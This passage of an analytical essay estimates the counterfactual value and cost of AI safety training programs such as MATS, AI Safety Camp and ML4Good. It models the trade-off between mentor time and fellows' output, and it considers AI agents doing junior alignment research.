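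This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from a few connected sources. MATS's interviews support its view that fellowships are an important hiring route, but MATS has a stake in that view because it trains researchers. Its finding that juniors are plentiful deserves more weight, since it does little to support the case for training more of them. Żurek had been around AI safety for only four months when she wrote, and she warns that she relied heavily on MATS and Kidd. Her review of technical hiring also draws on Teichman's interviews, so its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

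### Questions for employers

Hiring managers know things about replacement that alumni can't. Thomas-Walters, who audited the 17 programs, suggests asking them at the point of hire who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. An employer could answer in a few minutes:

- Would this post have existed without this candidate?
- How many other finalists would you have been willing to hire?
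- If there were none, would you have left the post empty, and for how long?
- How much of this person's work do you expect the runner-up could have done?

Scores that the employer gave the hire and the runner-up before the decision would be better evidence than a later comparison. A manager who has worked with someone for a year may find it hard to imagine having chosen anybody else, and will have forgotten the runner-up.

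Employers also have hiring records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Thomas-Walters proposes looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often organizations readvertise them, and how many people apply for each type of role. Long vacancies would suggest a shortage of qualified candidates, but a job may also stay open because managers are too busy to interview. She would therefore also ask why searches failed, because a lack of qualified candidates and a lack of time to supervise new hires have opposite implications for a training program.

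The career-advice group 80,000 Hours has come close to collecting this evidence. It reported 15 headhunting cases in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. This makes it more likely that the introduction mattered, but the employer might still have had a runner-up who was nearly as good.

Answers from one employer can also overstate replacement. The runner-up for a job may take another post in the field that would have stayed empty, in which case the field still gains a researcher. Or they may displace someone else, who displaces someone else in turn. An evaluator could follow runners-up for a year to see how many leave the field, though this would not trace the whole chain.

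### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has the most detailed public estimate of the cost of a new alignment researcher. The camp groups people interested in AI safety into teams, and each team works on a project with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which tries to estimate how many participants became researchers and would not have done so otherwise.

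Arb surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10%. Since people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, it also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which took place online. These camps were old enough for participants to have published since. Arb then narrowed the group in two steps:

1. It found 21 people (21%) who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, leaving out their camp project and any follow-up to it.
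2. It removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. Eight people (8%) remained who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the four would be 1.6% of all 249 participants. Sam Holton, who led the work, estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

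The organizers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. Its calculation gives the first two columns of costs below, while the last applies the 1.6% floor to the same budgets:

| Annual budget | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers | 1.6% become researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

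Arb's headline estimate is $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, the two middle values of its range from $6,000 to $60,000. With eight people out of 101, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The bigger uncertainty is whether those eight people needed the camp to enter the field. Arb Research warns that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so someone whose involvement suddenly increased may not have needed it. Excluding experienced researchers solves part of this problem, but a computer science student with no publications could also have been heading into the field already. Arb had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, so it had to judge each case from what the person did before and after the camp.

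Arb also set the bar for becoming a researcher at a single publication. That is much easier to achieve than the full-time job that the ARENA example counts, so the camp's $12,000 to $30,000 can't be compared with ARENA's £61,000. Arb's measure would also miss anyone who does safety work at a company without publishing.

In terms of the formula, Arb estimated *P* × *a* and left out *b*. If half of the new researchers had taken a job or grant that would otherwise have supported someone about as good, the headline range would double to $24,000 to $60,000. Arb does discuss this problem when it compares a funder paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year with paying about $40,000 to create a new one. A new researcher who finds a university or company salary costs the funder nothing more, but one who applies to the same funder competes with existing researchers, and if the field lacks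 money, training more people won't advance it.

In January 2024, Holton guessed that creating researchers was the slightly better choice. The case for this looks weaker if the field now has more juniors than it can supervise. In Holton's discussion with readers, one commenter already argued that the field can absorb only as many people as it has good research leads to direct them, and that the assessment should have accounted for this.

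The evaluators were not fully independent of the camp. Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Yagudin and Gavin Leech, Arb's directors, are camp alumni with friends in that community. Holton investigated separately, but the directors and the organizers could comment before publication. The assessment also presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. These ties are a reason to check its judgments about individuals, though Arb also published the 1.6% figure, which is much less favorable to the camp.

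A low cost per researcher doesn't show that the camp is a better investment than MATS. Many people go from the camp to MATS, so, as Holton agreed, the two programs are complements and their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable. If someone needed both, the cost of adding that researcher includes what both programs spent on them.

### ML4Good's short bootcamps

ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps in two tracks, one technical and one on governance and strategy, and pays participants' costs. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there until recently, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp in 2022, and that the bootcamp was the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. However, people who give up a week for a bootcamp may already be more committed than those who attend a talk.

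An average ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000, mostly for staff, and takes about 20 people, or €1,500 per person. ML4Good runs around 12 a year. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a grant of £709,496 to ML4Good over two years. That is about £29,600 for each of 24 bootcamps, so the €30,000 probably includes most overheads.

ML4Good's 2026 impact assessment has no comparison group, so its cost per outcome corresponds to program cost ÷ *P*, with no adjustment for *a* or *b*. At €30,000 per bootcamp, two placements from one bootcamp would cost €15,000 each. If *a* and *b* were each one half, as in the ARENA example, the cost per added researcher would be €60,000.

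Short programs can look cheap on this measure because others pay for the rest of the training. Someone who attends ML4Good for eight days may need ARENA, a fellowship and a year of supervision before an employer will hire them. ML4Good may still have been decisive if it persuaded them to start, but €60,000 would be only part of the total cost.

### Organizations that create jobs

The formula counts each alumnus as at most one researcher, which is too low for someone who founds an organization. When MATS asked alumni in its 2024 survey about impact that its other questions had missed, about 20% described some, and several had started organizations to pursue a particular research agenda. A new organization increases the number of jobs, so its founder can add researchers without taking anyone's place.

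Suppose one ARENA alumnus founds a group with ten jobs. Six of those jobs would not have existed elsewhere, and half of the people in those six would not otherwise have worked in the field. The founder would then have added three researchers, raising the total in the ARENA example from one to four and cutting the cost per added researcher from £246,000 to about £61,000, still excluding salaries.

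How many of the ten posts are new depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. If a grantmaker would have spent it on similar jobs at another group, the founder has mostly moved those jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives some reason to think the money might have gone unspent, in which case it can pay for new posts. It cites a former grantmaker's estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and that they often pass up promising opportunities for lack of time. But Żurek found no solid evidence that the field lacks founders, and guesses that of the few dozen organizations started each year, perhaps only a few have much impact.

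Two programs can claim credit for the same organization, as they can for the same placement. AI Safety Camp's organizers list two founders and four employees of Apollo Research among their alumni, and MATS counts Apollo among its main successes.

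## Mentor time and whether added juniors raise an agenda's output

Program budgets leave out the research that mentors give up to supervise. If that research would have been worth more than what the fellows produce, adding fellows lowers the total value of an agenda's research, even if every fellow publishes a paper and later finds a job.

### A model of the trade

For one mentor over one program:

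net agenda output = *N* × *q* − *r* × (*N* × *h* + *F*)

*N* is the number of fellows, and *q* is what each adds to the agenda. *h* is the number of hours the mentor spends on each fellow, including messages and comments on drafts. *F* is the number of hours the mentor spends regardless of *N*, such as time preparing projects. *r* is what the mentor would produce in an hour of their own research.

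Suppose a mentor takes four fellows for 12 weeks and spends 1.5 hours a week on each, plus two hours a week regardless of the number of fellows. That comes to (4 × 1.5 + 2) × 12 = 96 hours. A mentor who writes a paper in 480 hours could have written 0.2 of a paper in that time. If each fellow adds a quarter of a paper, the four add one paper. Counting all papers equally, the agenda's net gain is 0.8 papers. The net gain is zero if the mentor's paper is worth five of the fellows' papers.

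In many fields, a small share of papers has most of the influence, so a mentor whose own work might start a new agenda should probably supervise less than one whose papers resemble what a good fellow could write.

In this example, each extra fellow costs the mentor 18 hours, or less than 4% of a paper, so even a weak fellow seems worth taking. But the calculation assumes that *q* stays at a quarter of a paper as the group grows. Now suppose the mentor spends eight hours a week in total, whatever the number of fellows, and that each extra fellow lowers everyone's output by 0.025 of a paper because there is less attention to go around:

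| Fellows | Mentor's weekly hours per fellow | Papers per fellow | Papers from all fellows | Net agenda output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Output peaks at seven fellows. The seventh produces 0.175 of a paper but lowers the output of the other six by 0.025 each, or 0.15 in total, so the agenda gains only 0.025. An evaluator who looked only at the seventh fellow's work would see a productive fellow and miss most of the loss. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever fellows compete for a mentor's time.

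### Hours and trade-offs at MATS and SPAR

The best figures for *h* come from the ten-week winter 2023–24 program, when MATS asked fellows how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0. MATS gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another, so each had about three of the 63 fellows. At the mean, three fellows × 3.0 hours × 10 weeks comes to 90 hours per mentor, close to the 96 in the invented case.

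The 90-hour figure may be too high, because three fellows in a one-hour group meeting would report a total of three hours when the mentor spent only one. The figure also leaves out *F*. MATS had enough coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read every application to decide who should take one. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda ran a five-week training phase for 30 people before taking ten as fellows. MATS has since moved the first review of applications to its own staff, which should have reduced *F* for most mentors.

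Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said time spent on one more fellow would have come at the expense of their own projects. When MATS asked how they would have spent the winter otherwise, 74% said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they couldn't get to during the program. Some mentors would have supervised people in another program instead, so closing MATS would not have freed all 90 of their hours for research.

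The same survey provides a rough guess at how much more a mentor's hour is worth than a fellow's. MATS asked both groups how large a grant they would accept in place of their meetings with a research manager, and how many productive hours those meetings had gained them. Among people who reported gaining hours, the answers implied that mentors valued an hour of their time at $690 and fellows at $160. At those prices, a fellow's 400 hours of work are worth $64,000, and 30 hours of a mentor's time cost $20,700.

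The trade looks good on these figures, but they only describe how people value their own time. Some of the grant also paid for things like encouragement, which may not have saved any hours. A break-even calculation is more robust. With 30 mentor hours per fellow, a mentor's hour would have to produce as much as 13 fellow hours for the agenda to lose output. That is possible for a strong senior researcher and a fellow who spends the first month learning the tools.

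SPAR mentors may get less work per hour of supervision than MATS mentors. For autumn 2025, Kairos expected most SPAR mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, depending on how many fellows they took and how closely they wanted to supervise. A mentor who spends one hour a week on each fellow gets ten hours of work per hour of supervision if the fellows each work ten hours a week, and five if they each work five. At MATS, mentors spent a mean of 3.0 hours for 40 hours of work, or about 13 hours of work per hour of supervision.

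Part-time fellows therefore need to be fairly independent to raise an agenda's net output. SPAR's mentors are often junior themselves, which lowers *r*, so less research is lost for each hour they spend mentoring. But Kairos doesn't require mentoring experience, and a mentor who is still learning to supervise probably gets less research out of each fellow.

### What mentors gained

On average, the winter 2023–24 mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10. The benefits they named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. However, many fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their particular agenda than had expected it to. MATS thinks first-time mentors hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

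This result is the closest MATS's surveys come to measuring net agenda output, and it counts against the claim that fellows repay a mentor's time during the program. It doesn't show a loss, since a mentor could be disappointed by a small gain. The survey also came too early to count most of the papers.

Mentors' descriptions of their biggest impact varied. One said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. Another credited MATS with "the whole line of steering vectors", a method for changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. A third thought the research output had mattered less than the practice at mentoring, which had put them three to six months ahead in their progress as a mentor. That mentor planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two.

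The model covers one program, so it leaves out gains of this last kind, and it also leaves out fellows who stay on the agenda. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents and learning, said that MATS had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. If that person works for three years with little supervision, the 30 or so hours she may have spent mentoring them as a fellow are few in comparison. An agenda could therefore lose output during every program and still gain overall if it keeps some of the people it trains.

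The average trade is probably better for MATS mentors than for senior researchers in general. All these mentors volunteered, and those for whom the trade went badly had little reason to return. Seven of the 23 winter mentors had mentored for MATS before, which is good evidence that supervising was worthwhile for them. Researchers with a higher *r*, or with agendas that are hard to explain, may never have applied. MATS also considers how prospective mentors would otherwise spend the time, and tries to avoid those whose own work would suffer most.

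Interest in mentoring has grown quickly. In summer 2023 MATS turned away only about two people who offered to mentor. It received 87 mentor applications for winter 2024–25 and 115 for summer 2025. Many researchers evidently expect to gain something from fellows, though for some the gain may be a future employee or a résumé entry rather than more research output.

### How many fellows each mentor gets

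According to MATS, the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 expected to take 223 fellows in total, or about 2.6 each. This suggests that most of them thought supervising more than two or three people would be a burden, though some may have asked for few fellows because they doubted that many strong candidates would apply.

MATS had planned for only 80 fellows. Twelve outside advisors rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10 and suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for each. MATS generally accepted anyone rated 7 or above and some of those between 5 and 7, to keep a range of research directions. It based each mentor's number of fellows on the advisors' views and, for returning mentors, on ratings by earlier fellows and by its own research managers. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows.

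That is an average of two fellows per mentor, yet the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. The figures are consistent because large groups contain more fellows. If one mentor has five fellows and two mentors have one each, the average is 2.3 per mentor, but most of the fellows are in the group of five. In summer 2024, the median fellow had shared a mentor with one other. The median fellow's group size is the relevant measure for *q*, and it rose from two to three within a year, so by this measure mentors' attention was spread more thinly.

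In winter 2023–24, when money was short, MATS tried to give each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most. An experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a new mentor got any, but the new mentor might get a first fellow before the experienced one got an eighth. This is the right rule under the model because it depends on what the next fellow would add, not on the average fellow's contribution. But MATS applied it by judgment, without measuring how output changes with group size.

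In its late-2025 interviews on hiring, MATS heard that quality suffers when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, but its report doesn't give a number. MATS could look for the limit in its own records by comparing the same mentor's fellows across larger and smaller cohort groups. Comparing different mentors would be misleading, because MATS gives more fellows to the mentors it rates highest.

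### Research managers and the extension

A program can also shift some of a mentor's work to its staff. In late 2023, MATS and one mentor, Ethan Perez, tried having a research manager meet each of his fellows weekly, ask what was holding them up, and send him a summary. MATS then offered research managers to most streams.

| Median answer, winter 2023–24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplished more because of research management | 10% | 10% |
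| Productive hours gained over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Grant they would accept instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |

These answers are not quite consistent. Ten extra hours would give a fellow who worked 400 hours 2.5% more time, not 10%. Better direction could explain the difference, but respondents may also have overestimated.

If the answers are roughly right, research managers help an agenda mainly by raising *q*. In the invented case, four fellows who each got 10% more done would add 0.1 of a paper, while the four hours the mentor saved would add less than 0.01. The mentors' other answers support this. All of them said they could have provided some of the same support, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. So for more than half of the mentors, the staff were mostly adding help that fellows would not otherwise have had.

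Of the mentors with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. People with that experience could be doing research themselves, so a full account would subtract the research manager's time as well as the mentor's.

The extension changes the ratio more. In its report on the spring 2024 extension, MATS says that mentors were less engaged than in the main program, fellows worked more independently, and research managers were more useful. Many fellows also said that the extension is often the only part of MATS in which they produce work that others can read. Mentors therefore spend much of their mentoring time before fellows produce much of their output.

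Counting only the ten-week program understates how much work fellows do per hour of mentor time, and counting only the extension overstates it. Suppose a fellow works 40 hours a week and uses three hours of mentor time a week for ten weeks, then one hour a week for the next 16. That is 1,040 hours of work for 46 hours of mentor time, or about 23 hours of work per mentor hour, compared with 13 in the main program alone. Fellows who leave after the main program may use nearly as much mentor time and produce far less.

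### Group size in other sciences

Like a stream, a university research group has one senior person directing several juniors, and such groups have existed long enough to study. In *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker studied 398 heads of life sciences groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. Group size was only extremely weakly related to citations and to the standing of the journals the groups published in.

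One more group head added about as many papers as five more group members, so they concluded that funders would get more papers by supporting more heads with small groups, unless a postdoc or doctoral student cost less than 20% as much as a head. The study compared different groups at one time, and good scientists tend both to publish more and to attract more staff, so the true gain from adding a person to a given group may be even smaller than it appears.

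For MATS, this favors many small streams over a few large ones, as long as the extra mentors are about as good. They may not be, since the mentors MATS rejects tend to have lower ratings. A doctoral student also stays for years and becomes more productive, while a fellow may leave after 12 weeks, so the one-fifth figure could be too generous for fellows. On the other hand, university groups usually pay for their staff, while a MATS mentor gets fellows for free.

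*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) has a stronger design and gives some idea of how much a senior scientist's involvement adds to other people's work. It followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. Since nobody chose when these scientists died, the drop is probably due to losing them. It is small enough to suggest that capable researchers can manage with little senior attention. But the collaborators were established academics, and a newcomer who loses a mentor halfway through a first project would surely lose more.

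### Measuring an agenda before and after

An evaluator could measure the whole agenda's output instead of estimating *q*, *h* and *r* separately. The evaluator would total the output of everyone on the agenda, weighted by quality, for the two years before it gained fellows and for the two years after, then do the same for similar agendas that gained none. Subtracting the change in the similar agendas' output from the change in the first agenda's output would estimate the effect of adding fellows, as in the comparison of conference attendees with non-attendees.

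An agenda's total output has to include the mentor's own papers. If supervising made the mentor publish less, the total falls, so the evaluator can account for the mentor's time without anyone logging hours. The total should also include papers by people who had nothing to do with the program. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared small research fields whose leading scientist had died with similar fields whose leader was still alive. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. A dominant group can apparently keep others out, and an evaluator would miss this effect by counting only that group's papers.

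In early 2024, MATS had about 60 fellows in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could steer the whole field.

Changes in how many MATS fellows work on each agenda make it possible to compare agendas' output, though MATS's retrospectives on its 2023 and 2024 programs don't include such a comparison. In winter 2023–24, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability and 17% on oversight and control, which would be about 28 and 11 fellows. A year later, 18 fellows worked on interpretability and 24 on oversight and control. If adding fellows raises an agenda's output, the number of good papers on oversight and control should have grown faster since then than the number on interpretability.

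Such a pattern would be weak evidence by itself. MATS moved fellows toward agendas that its advisors and funders found promising, and AI companies and other funders were probably shifting toward the same agendas. The evaluator could check whether the two agendas were already diverging before the shift, and could also compare groups within each agenda that took fellows with groups that didn't.

Another approach is to compare a single agenda's output before and after juniors joined. Kosoy had published on her agenda for years before she mentored for MATS, and few other people worked on it, so it would be fairly easy to list all the work from both periods. Steering vectors are less suitable, because that line of work may have begun at MATS and so have no earlier output to compare. One agenda can provide only a case study, because its output might have changed for many other reasons.

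The most promising comparison may be between mentors whom the advisors rated just above the usual cutoff for getting fellows in winter 2024–25 and those rated just below it. An evaluator could follow both groups for two years and count all the work by each mentor and anyone they supervised. This wouldn't require randomization, and the rejected mentors' output would show what an agenda produces when its leader doesn't spend time mentoring fellows.

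The sample would be small, since winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 together had about 200 mentor applications, including some from people who applied twice. Even if half of the applications led to fellows and all were close enough to the acceptance cutoff to use, the comparison could reliably detect only differences in output of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Rejected mentors could also have taken fellows from SPAR. But the comparison would test the claim that fellows "expand" a mentor's capacity, which no survey of accepted mentors can do.

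### Agendas that divide into experiments and agendas that wait for ideas

An average over all agendas would hide a large difference in how much mentor time a paper needs. Suppose only the mentor can find the idea for a paper and check that the argument works, and that this takes 20 hours on an experimental agenda and 200 on a theoretical one. A mentor with 96 hours could then support almost five experimental papers but only about half of a theoretical one. If four fellows could write one paper between them, the number of fellows would limit output on the experimental agenda. On the theoretical agenda the mentor's time would be the limit, so eight fellows would produce no more than four.

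Interpretability and model evaluation are closer to the experimental case. For example, one fellow can test whether a method also works on another model, and someone else can test it on the next. Both areas have public software and tutorials that fellows can learn from without taking up a mentor's time. This helps explain how Nanda could supervise ten fellows in a single program, although his long training phase also meant that they already knew the methods.

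Theoretical agendas can still gain from fellows who bring ideas of their own. If a fellow had a 5% chance of opening a line of work worth ten papers, the expected gain would be half a paper, twice what the fellows in the invented case add. A small evaluation could easily miss this gain, because there would be a 36% chance that none of 20 such fellows succeeded. In that case, the agenda would look like a waste of its mentors' time. The steering vectors example suggests that such successes happen, but one mentor's recollection is weak evidence of how often.

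### AI agents that do junior research

In the model, extra research work can come only from people. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did the kind of work fellows often do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace and a deliberately vague starting point. They shared a forum and could send their attempts to a server for scoring.

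The agents outperformed the human researchers, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the human baseline was two people who spent seven days on four existing methods, which is a short time for an open problem. The Decoder also reports that the gains disappeared in production, which seriously limits the value of the winning methods.

The later study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), reported stronger results. Claude agents found a way to fix each of ten alignment failures in other models, such as deception, without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic was testing its own product, so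 an outside replication would be valuable.

These agents are also cheap to run. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), an article on the study, puts each agent's model usage at about $4 an hour, against $150 an hour for a human researcher. The article notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $4 excludes costs such as the hardware for training. Even at several times $4 an hour, a mentor could afford far more agents than fellows.

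*N* then stops being scarce for this kind of work, and *F* matters more. The agents could improve because each attempt got a score, and someone had to build tests that were hard to cheat. When a problem has a good test, a mentor could spend a few days on the setup and then start dozens of attempts. No such test exists for a question such as whether an agenda rests on a mistaken idea of how AI systems will fail.

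The standard for *q* also rises. In the invented case, each fellow's quarter of a paper took 24 hours of the mentor's time (96 ÷ 4). If the mentor could set up an equally useful project for agents and check the results in less than 24 hours, the agents would add more to the agenda than the fellows, but not if this took longer.

Fellows use agents too, so the outcome depends on who benefits more. If agents double what both the mentor and the fellows produce, the net gain in the example doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 papers. If they double only the mentor's own output, the net gain falls to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The interviews from late 2025 suggested that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, which would move the net gain closer to 0.6. But Wen and colleagues also say that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, agents and fellows can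 work on different problems without displacing each other.

### Choosing which projects are worth doing

Agents would save mentors more time if they could also judge research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from questions behind real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality, and a model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

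| Who judged the pairs | Agreement with the researcher's choice |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Fable 5, the best model, at its highest effort | 60% |
| Fable 5 at low effort | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best model may be barely better than guessing. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce. Agents that can run an experiment well still seem to need a person to choose it, so that part of *h* remains for now.

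The 77% figure overstates how reliable the humans were, because Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. Researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question before discussion and with no filter for confidence. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only high-confidence judgments were counted. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 23%, the researchers expected different results from the experiments.

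Researchers' first judgments of which proposal was better agreed little more often than chance, so a mentor's choice of project may add less to *q* than mentors tend to think. This evidence is limited because many raters had less experience than a typical MATS mentor and sometimes judged work outside their specialty. Similar disagreement would affect any attempt to weight an agenda's papers for quality, so each paper would need more than one grader, and graders should discuss their scores before finalizing them.

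Fellows contributed to this work. Baig was in Anthropic's fellowship, and Wen and colleagues did part of their research through it. So juniors could still add to an agenda in 2026, at least at a company that can supply models and computing power.

The skills fellows need are changing, however. In winter 2023–24, fellows rated their research taste (their ability to choose and adjust a direction without help) only 1.35 points higher on a 10-point scale after the program than before it. People interviewed in late 2025 thought that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. If agents take over more of the experiments, mentors may spend fewer hours on debugging and more on teaching judgment and checking results. MATS could test this by asking mentors to record their hours on each of these tasks, since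 its winter survey asked only how long they spent communicating with fellows.
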